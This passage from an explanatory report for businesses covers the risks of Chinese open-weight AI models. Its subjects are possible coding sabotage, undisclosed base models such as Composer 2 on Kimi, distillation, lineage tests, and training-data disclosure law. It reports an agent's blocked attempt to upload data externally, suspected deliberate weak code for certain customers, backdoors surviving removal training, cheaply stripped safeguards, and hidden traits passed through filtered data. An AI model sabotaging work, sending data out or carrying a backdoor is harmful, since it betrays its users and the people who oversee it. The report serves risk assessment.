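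The remaining possibility is that the differences come from chance or a non-political effect of the wording. For example, a model might write a more elaborate program for a defence contractor than for a football club, and make more mistakes in it. Chance or wording could easily account for the smaller changes in Booz Allen's chart. They are less convincing explanations for CrowdStrike's results, which cluster around censored subjects, or for Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors.

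Several tests could help to separate these explanations:

| Test | If it is sabotage | If it is a side effect of censorship | If it is chance or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the study with new samples | The gap remains | The gap remains | A chance gap shrinks; a wording effect remains |
| Compare a bank in Tibet with one in Texas | The gap follows the saboteur's targets | The code for Tibet is worse | No consistent difference |
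| Test a version from before the political training | The gap may already be there | No gap | A wording effect may already be there |
| Examine the training data and rewards | They favour weak code for chosen customers | They cover political subjects, not weak code | Neither |

Outsiders can run the first two tests on any model they can use, and the third if the developer has released an earlier version. The last test is the only one likely to prove sabotage, but usually only the developer can run it. For now, sabotage is only a suspicion, and a side effect of political training seems the best explanation for the results on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder, though the evidence for Qwen depends heavily on a company that sells the remedy. The difference is a practical risk whatever its cause, since CrowdStrike and Hirundo measured it in models that anyone can download.

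### How a buyer could run its own test

A single alarming answer proves very little. In October 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address after a user asked it to write a detection rule. According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), the AI company Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, which blocked the connection. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), by the security company Check Point, describes replaying the moment 64 times. The destination varied between replays, which makes a backdoor with one fixed address less likely but doesn't exclude other kinds.

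The retailer could apply the same idea to a coding model with a *paired test*. It would write two versions of each prompt, using tasks from its own work and changing only whether the program is "for an American retailer" or "for a Chinese retailer". Because both versions name a country and an industry, a difference in the results is more likely to come from the nationality. The retailer would request ten programs for each version, in random order, so that any change the provider makes during the test affects both versions about equally. Somebody who doesn't know which prompt produced which program would then run the programs and attack them. The retailer should keep separate counts of refusals and of programs that don't run.

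The first few results might look like this:

| Task | Flawed programs out of 10, American retailer | Flawed programs out of 10, Chinese retailer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login page | 4 | 3 | +10 points |
| Refund form | 2 | 4 | −20 points |
| Order export | 6 | 3 | +30 points |

The average difference is about 7 points, but three tasks are far too few to mean anything. Suppose the retailer tests 50 tasks, or 1,000 programs in all, and finds flaws in 35% of the American versions and 30% of the Chinese ones. With ten programs per version, chance alone gives the differences a standard deviation of about 20 points from task to task. The standard error of the average difference is

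20 / √50 = 2.8 points.

The true gap could therefore be from about −1 to 11 points, so the retailer still wouldn't know whether a gap existed. With 200 tasks, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points and the range would narrow to between 2 and 8. Adding tasks is usually better than adding repeats, because the result depends less on the peculiarities of a few programs.

The retailer should choose its main comparison and the number of programs before it starts, so that it isn't tempted to stop when the result looks interesting. It should also decide how to analyse the results. NIST, the US standards agency, argues in AI 800-3 that evaluations are more valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model. If the retailer runs the weights itself, it can first reproduce one of the model's published scores to check that it has set up the model correctly, as CAISI did with DeepSeek.

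If the American versions turn out worse, the retailer could use another model. It could also leave its name and country out of its prompts, though the model might still find them in the code it is editing. Luria points out that running the model in-house wouldn't help, because the weakness is in the code the model writes.

Even if there is no gap, the code may not be safe. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study funded by the security company Checkmarx. Four American models solved 83% to 95% of the coding tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that code from more than 100 models passed the security company Veracode's checks only 56% of the time. The retailer therefore needs to test generated code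 before it goes live, whichever country the model comes from.

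## Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash: products built on another developer's model

A business can use a Chinese model without knowing it, because another company can download open weights, train them further and sell the result under its own name. Intercom still declines to name the model behind its support product. Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, also did not name its base model, but a user identified it within hours.

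### How a developer identified the model inside Composer 2

In March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, a coding model it described as "frontier-level coding intelligence". VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reported that the announcement did not mention that Anysphere had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

Cursor sends its requests to a server. A developer named Fynn routed them through a *proxy*, a program that relays traffic and lets its owner read it, and found the Kimi model's name in one request.

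A name in a request is weak evidence by itself, since an operator can give a model any name it likes. According to besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot's staff tested Composer 2's *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. This is also weak evidence by itself, because anyone can reuse a published tokenizer. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, while VentureBeat credits Fynn.

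Anysphere admitted that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention this "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. Lee Robinson, another employee, wrote in a post quoted by Dataconomy that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. That helps explain why Composer 2 and Kimi get different test scores, but it doesn't measure how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi.

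The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training that Anysphere added to Kimi. Anysphere first continued Kimi's general training on a large collection of text that was mostly code. It then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Both stages adjusted Kimi's existing weights, so Composer 2 could have kept any of Kimi's behavior that the extra training didn't change.

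Anysphere has been more open since then. *A technical report on Composer 2*, by Rush on the company's website, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, and Cursor has disclosed that Composer 2.5 uses the same base. The company is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

Moonshot publicly congratulated Anysphere and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". According to besthub.dev, Moonshot's tokenizer team had earlier questioned whether Anysphere was complying with Kimi's licence, which requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display Kimi's name prominently. Besthub.dev argues that Anysphere must be over the limit because investors valued it at $29.3 billion, but a valuation doesn't show how much revenue a company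 has, and the partnership may have had its own terms.

Unlike a reseller that swaps models, Anysphere served the model it had advertised. But an undisclosed base model is still a practical risk. If the retailer had banned Chinese models, its programmers could have broken the ban simply by using Cursor.

### What Airbnb and DoorDash run

Composer 2 also caught the attention of Congress. In April 2026, two Republican-led committees, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they chose them and what contact they had had with the developers, according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

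The committees added DoorDash in July. Earlier that month, its co-founder Andy Fang had written that the company was using Kimi K2.6 in its internal code review system, and that this worked better than using American models alone. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026) that the committees gave DoorDash two weeks to list every Chinese model it used and every safety test it had run on them.

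The committees published their findings on November 20. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb's statement and the committees' figures could both be true, because the statement gives no total to compare with those figures.

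DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese companies, IANS reported. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families in approved use, each of which had cost at least $5,000 to run. The minimum total of $125,000 is small for a company of DoorDash's size, so many of the 25 could be used only in small projects.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one model could take up to six months, because it had built that model into a larger system. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American phone networks. DoorDash's answer suggests that most models would be far easier to replace than that equipment. But the chairmen are right that models are harder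 to trace, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products.

Spending figures don't help much with tracing Chinese models, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Downloads indicate demand better, though they don't show which models ended up in products. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models.

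### Where the data goes and what the weights bring

A company that uses a Chinese model could be exposing its customers' data to a Chinese company, or it could be using weights with unwanted behaviour. These risks need different remedies. If the retailer used Kimi, it could reach the model in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who receives the messages | What comes from Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's hosted service | Moonshot | The weights and the service |
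| An American reseller | The reseller | The weights |
| The retailer's own servers | Nobody outside the retailer | The weights |
| A product like Composer 2 | The product's maker and its hosting company | The weights, changed by further training |

The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. Some risk remains because a model that works as an agent can try to send data somewhere itself, as one of Alibaba's did in October. So the retailer should still block outside connections.

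Moving the server doesn't change the weights, so it wouldn't fix the weaker code that CrowdStrike and Hirundo found in two Chinese models. An American company that builds on such a model could pass the problem on to its customers.

Further training may or may not remove an inherited habit. The committees reported that somebody had cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, so inherited safeguards can be cheap to remove. But the backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted survived training meant to remove them. Somebody would have to test Composer 2 itself to find out what it has kept from Kimi.

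The committees also found that a Chinese military tender required DeepSeek, and that large American companies use some of the same model families as Chinese military projects. This is weak evidence of danger, because anyone, including an army, can download these models. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny describes a case where one of the three companies' Chinese models harmed a customer.

### Bills of materials and other proposals

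The committees made 12 recommendations. The main ones, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, include a standard for recording where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an American programme to develop open-weight models. The committees also recommended banning Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the federal ban would allow narrow waivers.

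A contractor could obey such a ban only if it knew what was inside the products it bought. The committees therefore propose an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models behind a product and their origins. An analyst quoted by longform.social recommends that the list cover the base model, every later modification, the datasets and the hosting location, and that suppliers keep updating it. A list for Composer 2 might look like this:

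| Entry | What is public |
|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot |
| Later changes | Continued training, then reinforcement learning, both by Anysphere |
| Datasets | Mostly code for the continued training; Moonshot doesn't release its own data |
| Hosting | Fireworks AI's platform |

Customers could have learned from the first line alone what Fynn had to find by intercepting traffic. But the supplier fills in the list and can leave out a base model it wants to hide. A contract that lets the customer cancel or claim damages would give the supplier a stronger reason to be honest. The retailer could also ask for notice before the base model changes, so it has time to repeat its refund tests.

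A label that gave only a country would be less useful. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the network equipment company Cisco, which found that such labels can hide the earlier models a product depends on and the behaviour it inherited. For example, Composer 2 is made by an American company, but its weights are partly Chinese in origin.

Reuters reported in November that the Trump administration is considering a simpler rule, which would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hope this would discourage the practice without a ban. Airbnb's guests would learn little about their own risk from such a notice, because it could be the same whether their messages went to China or stayed in the United States. A milder bill in Congress, the READ AI Models Act, would have NIST write voluntary templates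 for documenting models. The House Science Committee approved it 35 to 0.

The companies have mostly defended their choices without addressing the bill of materials. Airbnb said it uses only a few Chinese models, through approved American providers that keep its data separate. DoorDash told the lawmakers that it supports American leadership in AI but wants the benefits to reach more than the few largest companies. China's embassy in Washington objected to "politicizing" trade and technology.

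Supporters of open weights put more emphasis on giving companies an alternative. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. The committees concede that American developers don't yet match the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility. In the ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A bill of materials would leave companies free to choose a model, but a ban imposed before a good alternative exists would therefore make them pay more or accept lower quality.

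### How a test can compare two sets of weights

Anyone with both sets of weights can check a supplier's claim about which model its own was built on. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed a test that looks for what remains of the original model. Comparing hashes doesn't work, because any further training changes them.

A language model passes text through a stack of *blocks*. Each block keeps its input and adds a correction, which it computes with tables of weights. In the simplest case there are two tables, W_in and W_out. The test multiplies them to get a square table M, with d rows and d columns:

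M = W_out × W_in.

Training makes the diagonal of M, from top left to bottom right, stand out in every model of this kind. Two unrelated models can therefore look slightly alike. To correct for this, the test takes the average of the diagonal numbers and subtracts it from each of them:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I.

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test then compares the two models' remainders R in every block, using a score that is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and averages the scores.

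In this invented example, each M has only two rows. Model B is a fine-tuned copy of A, and C is unrelated.

| Model | M (first row; second row) | R (first row; second row) | Similarity to A using M | Similarity to A using R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, 1; 0, −1 | −1, 1; 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2.9, 1.1; 0.1, −1.1 | −0.9, 1.1; 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| C | −1.5, 1; −1, −2.5 | 0.5, 1; −1, −0.5 | 0.74 | 0 |

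The diagonal averages −2 in all three models. The subtraction removes C's strong resemblance to A. The effect is much smaller in real models, whose tables have hundreds or thousands of rows. In small language models that Thakur and Khoury trained, the subtraction reduced the false similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Two fine-tuned descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B scored 0.995 and 0.996 against it on the same test. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same shape all scored within 0.0004 of zero. Composer 2 also had a lot of extra training on code, so its score against Kimi might be closer to Code Llama's than to those of the two fine-tuned models.

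The test declares two models related if they score higher than every unrelated model in the comparison. With seven unrelated models, this rule guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most one in eight. The size of the gap in scores is more persuasive, at least for LLaMA-2.

A dishonest supplier could shuffle a model's neurons, which reorders the weights without changing the answers. When Thakur and Khoury did this to four public models, their own score didn't change, but simpler comparisons of weights lost more than 93% of their signal. A different attack did defeat their test in one experiment on a small network, lowering the score to the level of unrelated models while reducing performance by only 1.5%.

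The test works only on models with the same number of blocks and the same width, and it doesn't show which of two related models came first. It also requires both sets of weights. Anysphere sells access to Composer 2 without publishing its weights, so the retailer couldn't run the test, but Anysphere could let an auditor run it privately.

The test doesn't detect distillation, even with access to the weights. A model trained on another model's answers may behave like it, but if it started from its own random weights, it has inherited none of the other model's weights. In the experiments, distilled models scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated ones. Thakur and Khoury designed the test this way to separate shared weights from similar behaviour. A buyer who also wants to detect distillation needs other evidence.

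### What American agencies say about Chinese developers

Most evidence of distillation comes from the companies whose models were queried, because they can see who sent the queries. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) of collecting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

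According to the agencies, the six companies hid who they were by spreading requests across cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". This broke the American developers' terms of use. The agencies acknowledge that distillation itself is a normal research method. The models they list as sources for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

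The accusation is relevant to the retailer's choice. The agencies wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model behind K3.1 Pro, and that it used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2, from which Moonshot developed K2.5. If they are right, Composer 2 descends from Kimi through its weights and from GPT-4o through its training data, and a lineage test could find only the connection to Kimi.

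Some of the advisory's dates don't fit the models' release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 had already come out that January. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but the dates in the advisory would still be wrong. This is a reason not to rely on every entry in the advisory's lists, though it doesn't undermine the whole accusation.

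The companies have said little in reply. Alibaba and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment for its November article, which also covered the distillation accusations. When the embassy complained about politics, it was responding to the proposed disclosure rule and did not deny any specific claim about distillation.

The agencies advise American developers to "subtly alter" the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. This could also affect honest customers, because one warning sign the agencies list is a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage. A retailer that moved its whole support desk to a hosted model in one day might fit that description. If the developer mistook the retailer for a distiller, the retailer would get worse answers, with no error message and no obvious way to find out why.

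### What a model can inherit from another model's answers

A distilled model learns whatever its training text openly teaches, including the mistakes of the model that wrote it. It can also pick up traits that no reader would find in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a *teacher* model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number list and trained a *student*, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

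The team repeated this with a teacher that had become generally harmful after training on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions.

The effect depends on the two models' starting points, and it did not appear reliably when the teacher and student came from different families, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. The same limit applied to the number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues, in which a model learned to answer in German.

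A short calculation shows why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount Δ, which is a list with one number for each weight. Let g be the list of how strongly each weight affects the output for some input. On that input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g · Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. To copy the teacher, the student changes its weights by

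η (g · Δ) g,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ in the same way:

η (g · Δ) (g · Δ) = η (g · Δ)².

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different list in place of g, and the result can be positive or negative. The calculation covers only one small step, but it fits the experiments.

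Hidden traits are therefore unlikely to pass this way from Claude to Kimi, because Anthropic and Moonshot trained their models from different starting weights. Kimi could still learn Claude's style or errors from the text itself. The risk is greater when a developer trains a new model on the answers of its own earlier one. For example, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5. A hidden trait could have passed between them if Anysphere had trained Composer 2.5 on text written by Composer 2, but there is no public evidence that Anysphere did this.

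No hidden trait is publicly known to have reached a commercial product through distillation, so the risk is still theoretical. Filtering the text would be a poor defence, since the number lists in the experiments passed on traits even after filtering. A developer could instead use a teacher model from an unrelated family, and would then mainly have to check the text's visible content.

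## What the law makes developers disclose about training data, and who carries the copyright risk

Anysphere named the model behind Composer 2 only after a user had discovered it. The European Union now requires developers to publish this kind of information and a summary of their training data, and California has its own law on training data. These documents are of some use to a business, but they usually don't show whether the developer had the right to use the material, an issue that has already cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

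### The EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of *general-purpose* models, which can handle many kinds of task, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official three-part form.

In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, and names any model already on the EU market that it modified to make this one. If Anysphere counted as the developer of a new model under EU rules, it would have to name Kimi K2.5 here. The developer also gives the date of its newest data, describes the languages covered, and says whether the training text is under a billion tokens, from a billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

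The second part covers the sources, and the required detail depends on the kind of source:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
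| Websites it crawled (collected automatically) | Its crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which of its products |
| Text written by other models | The names of those models, if they are on the market |

In the third part, the developer explains how it respected website owners' refusal to let others mine their content, and how it removed illegal material.

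These rules leave a lot out. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. For a developer that trained on 12 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be

0.03 × 12 trillion = 360 billion tokens.

A developer could therefore leave a dataset unnamed even if it was bigger than all the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 poisoning experiment. If the same developer had also crawled five million websites, it would have to list only 500,000 of them, and the retailer's own shop might be among the other 4.5 million. Small companies only have to list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

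The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets. Developers don't have to list individual books or articles, or give the proportions of their sources. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used a particular website.

The EU summary's entry for text written by other models could be useful to a retailer considering Kimi. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude, an accurate summary for K3 would name Claude.

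### Dates, open weights and fines

Since the rule took effect on August 2, 2025, a developer that puts a new model on the EU market must publish the summary by launch day. For models already on the market when the rule took effect, the deadline is August 2, 2027. A developer that trains a model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some other paperwork but not from this summary. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so it gets no extra time if Moonshot offers it in the EU. A retailer that only uses the model has nothing to file. If the retailer changed a model so much that EU rules treated the retailer as the developer of a new one, it would have to name the original and summarise only the data it had added.

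The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the developer filled in the form correctly, but not whether the model learned from any particular book. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody outside the company confirms the answers. If a developer ticks "no" for user data, its customers have to trust that answer.

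### What developers have published

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for these summaries and grades them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its method. An evaluator works through up to 242 checks, scores each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gives more weight to the important ones. Each summary then gets two grades, one for transparency (how clear and complete the answers are) and one for usefulness (how easily a reader can find and understand them).

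The evaluators can't see the training data, so a high grade means that the developer filled in the form well, not that its answers are true. A developer can also score well while disclosing little, because the form requires very little information about licensed data. Bria AI, which makes image models, reported using only licensed data and got a B+ for transparency.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began, reported that most summaries earned about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which version. The version matters to anyone worried about propaganda, because later ones contain far more pages from the Pravda network.

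The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one, and cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

Open weights don't guarantee a good summary of the training data. Apertus 1.5, whose developers also publish the data itself, got a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The hosted models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got a C+ and a C for transparency, and both got a D+ for usefulness. But the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ on both measures, and Microsoft's Phi-4, also open-weight, came last with a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Phi-4's grades may be somewhat unfair, because Microsoft never labelled the graded document as an EU summary.

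Neither Moonshot nor Alibaba is on the list, even among the developers with missing summaries, though the lab calls that part preliminary. The retailer might still ask Moonshot for a summary and treat a refusal as a reason to prefer another model.

### A hosted and an open-weight model compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) covers a hosted model. Hugging Face published a summary for SmolLM3-3B, a small model that anyone can download. The table combines OpenAI's statement about earlier models with accounts of the two summaries by Maynard, Blankvoort and colleagues, and the AI Accountability Lab in its *GPT-5.5* evaluation.

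| Item | GPT-5.5 | SmolLM3-3B | What a business still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | Not made from one | Made from one, without details | What SmolLM3 inherited |
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | The actual amounts |
| Other media | Images, audio and video | None | How much of each OpenAI used |
| Public datasets | Yes | Yes, and described almost perfectly | How much each dataset contributed |
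| Crawled websites | No list of sites | The developer ran no crawler | Whether OpenAI used the business's own site |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | No | Whose data OpenAI used |
| Text from other models, and other sources | 93% for transparency | 60%, partly because some answers were in the wrong field | How much of this text each model learned from |
| Overall grades | C+ and D+ | B+ and B+ | Whether the answers are true |

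The retailer can learn from OpenAI's summary that GPT-5.5 has no undisclosed base model, assuming the statement is accurate. It can also see that OpenAI trains on some of its users' data. The retailer would have to read its contract to find out whether that data could include its shoppers' messages.

SmolLM3's summary is more useful because a business can download the linked public datasets and search them for its own pages or for a particular false claim. The business would still have to trust that the weights came from training on these datasets, unless the developer had provided a way to check.

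A business can learn little about either model from the reported amount of training text. Maynard notes that a 3-billion-parameter model and a leading hosted one now fall into the same band, which has no upper limit.

The retailer couldn't use either summary to rule out poisoned data or pirated books. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it had read by August mentioned a data source that was the subject of a lawsuit over AI training. OpenAI states in the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its answers about the types and quantities of data apply to all later releases of that model, so a customer can't use the summary to tell whether one release was trained on different data than the last.

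### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to generative AI available to the public in California, whether the developer rents it out or releases the weights. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of its datasets covering twelve topics. These include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026).

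The retailer could learn from such a summary that a model's training data includes copyrighted works. That is true of almost any model trained on the web, and it doesn't show whether the developer needed permission to use those works or had it.

xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the company also relied on the constitutional right to free speech, which can include a right not to speak.

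On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed, but developers have to comply unless a court decides otherwise. In July, California's attorney general told the appeals court that the law gives consumers facts that help them choose between models, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. A ruling was expected later in the year, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

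xAI's argument would be stronger if it kept all such information private. But it has published EU summaries for at least two models, including Grok 4.5, which got a C for both transparency and usefulness. The two laws don't require exactly the same details, so publishing one summary doesn't prove that the other would reveal no secrets.

### The wider pattern

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores what companies disclose about training data and other subjects, such as a model's risks and its effects on society. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the 13 companies and the model each was scored on. Seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted their own reports. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

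The scores ranged from 95 out of 100 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. In December 2025, Stanford HAI wrote that those two companies shared no information about the data used to build their models. Both have since published EU summaries, which suggests that the law led them to disclose information when public criticism had not. Midjourney's summary received only a D for transparency.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that, on questions about what goes into a model, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses got about five times as many points on average as the other nine. Business customers may be asking for this information, or companies with less to hide may be choosing to sell to businesses. With only four companies in the group, a single score, such as IBM's, could also shift the average considerably.

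A good score for one model doesn't guarantee the same disclosure for the next. The index scored IBM on Granite 3.3, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find EU summaries for four newer Granite models. The index is also a year old, and most of the models in it have newer versions.

### The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books. Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). That left a dispute over where Anthropic got its copies, which the company settled in 2025, before trial.

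The settlement covers books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered the copyright in the United States in time. That left 482,460 works. By April 2026 their owners had claimed 440,490 of them (91.3%), according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

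Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives a calculation of what remains for each claimed work after about $122.5 million in legal fees and other costs:

($1,500,000,000 − $122,461,308) / 440,490 = about $3,127.

Authors often have to split their awards with their publishers. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments were expected the week of November 23, 2026, and would cover about 70% of each award. Three law firms had filed two appeals over the legal fees, and a copyright owner covered by the settlement had appealed its terms, including the exclusion of unregistered books.

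Anthropic is paying all of it, in four instalments. Its customers pay nothing directly, but they also get no protection from the deal. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, frees only Anthropic, its subsidiaries and their people from claims. The owner of a book on the list could still bring several kinds of lawsuit:

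| Claim | Does the settlement end it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic downloaded the book and trained on it before August 25, 2025 | Yes, unless the owner opted out |
| Anthropic copied the book again after that date | No |
| Claude reproduced part of the book in an answer | No |
| A business infringed the copyright itself, for example by publishing that answer | No |

The law firm Ropes & Gray also stressed in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) that the deal does not protect Anthropic from future claims. Some copyright owners kept their past claims by opting out, and Writer Beware reports that 100 of these authors and publishers have filed their own lawsuits.

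Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. It told the court that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of any model it has released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). If so, Claude's customers never used a model trained on those files, though they can't check this themselves. The statement also shows that a developer can owe a large sum for how it acquired data, whether or not the data ended up in a product.

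Unlawfully acquired training material is therefore a practical risk for developers. A business could not have learned about it by testing Claude, and an EU summary would not have had to list any of the books.

### Who pays if somebody sues the retailer

Suppose the retailer sells books, and its support model answers a customer's question about a novel by reproducing two pages of it. The publisher could sue the retailer for showing those pages. The retailer would then want an *indemnity*, a promise by its supplier to defend it and pay the resulting costs.

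According to Cooley, many hosted services offer protection against copyright claims, while self-hosted open weights may come with none. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so the retailer should check whether the contract it is signing covers claims about the training data as well as the model's answers, and whether it limits the amount the provider will pay.

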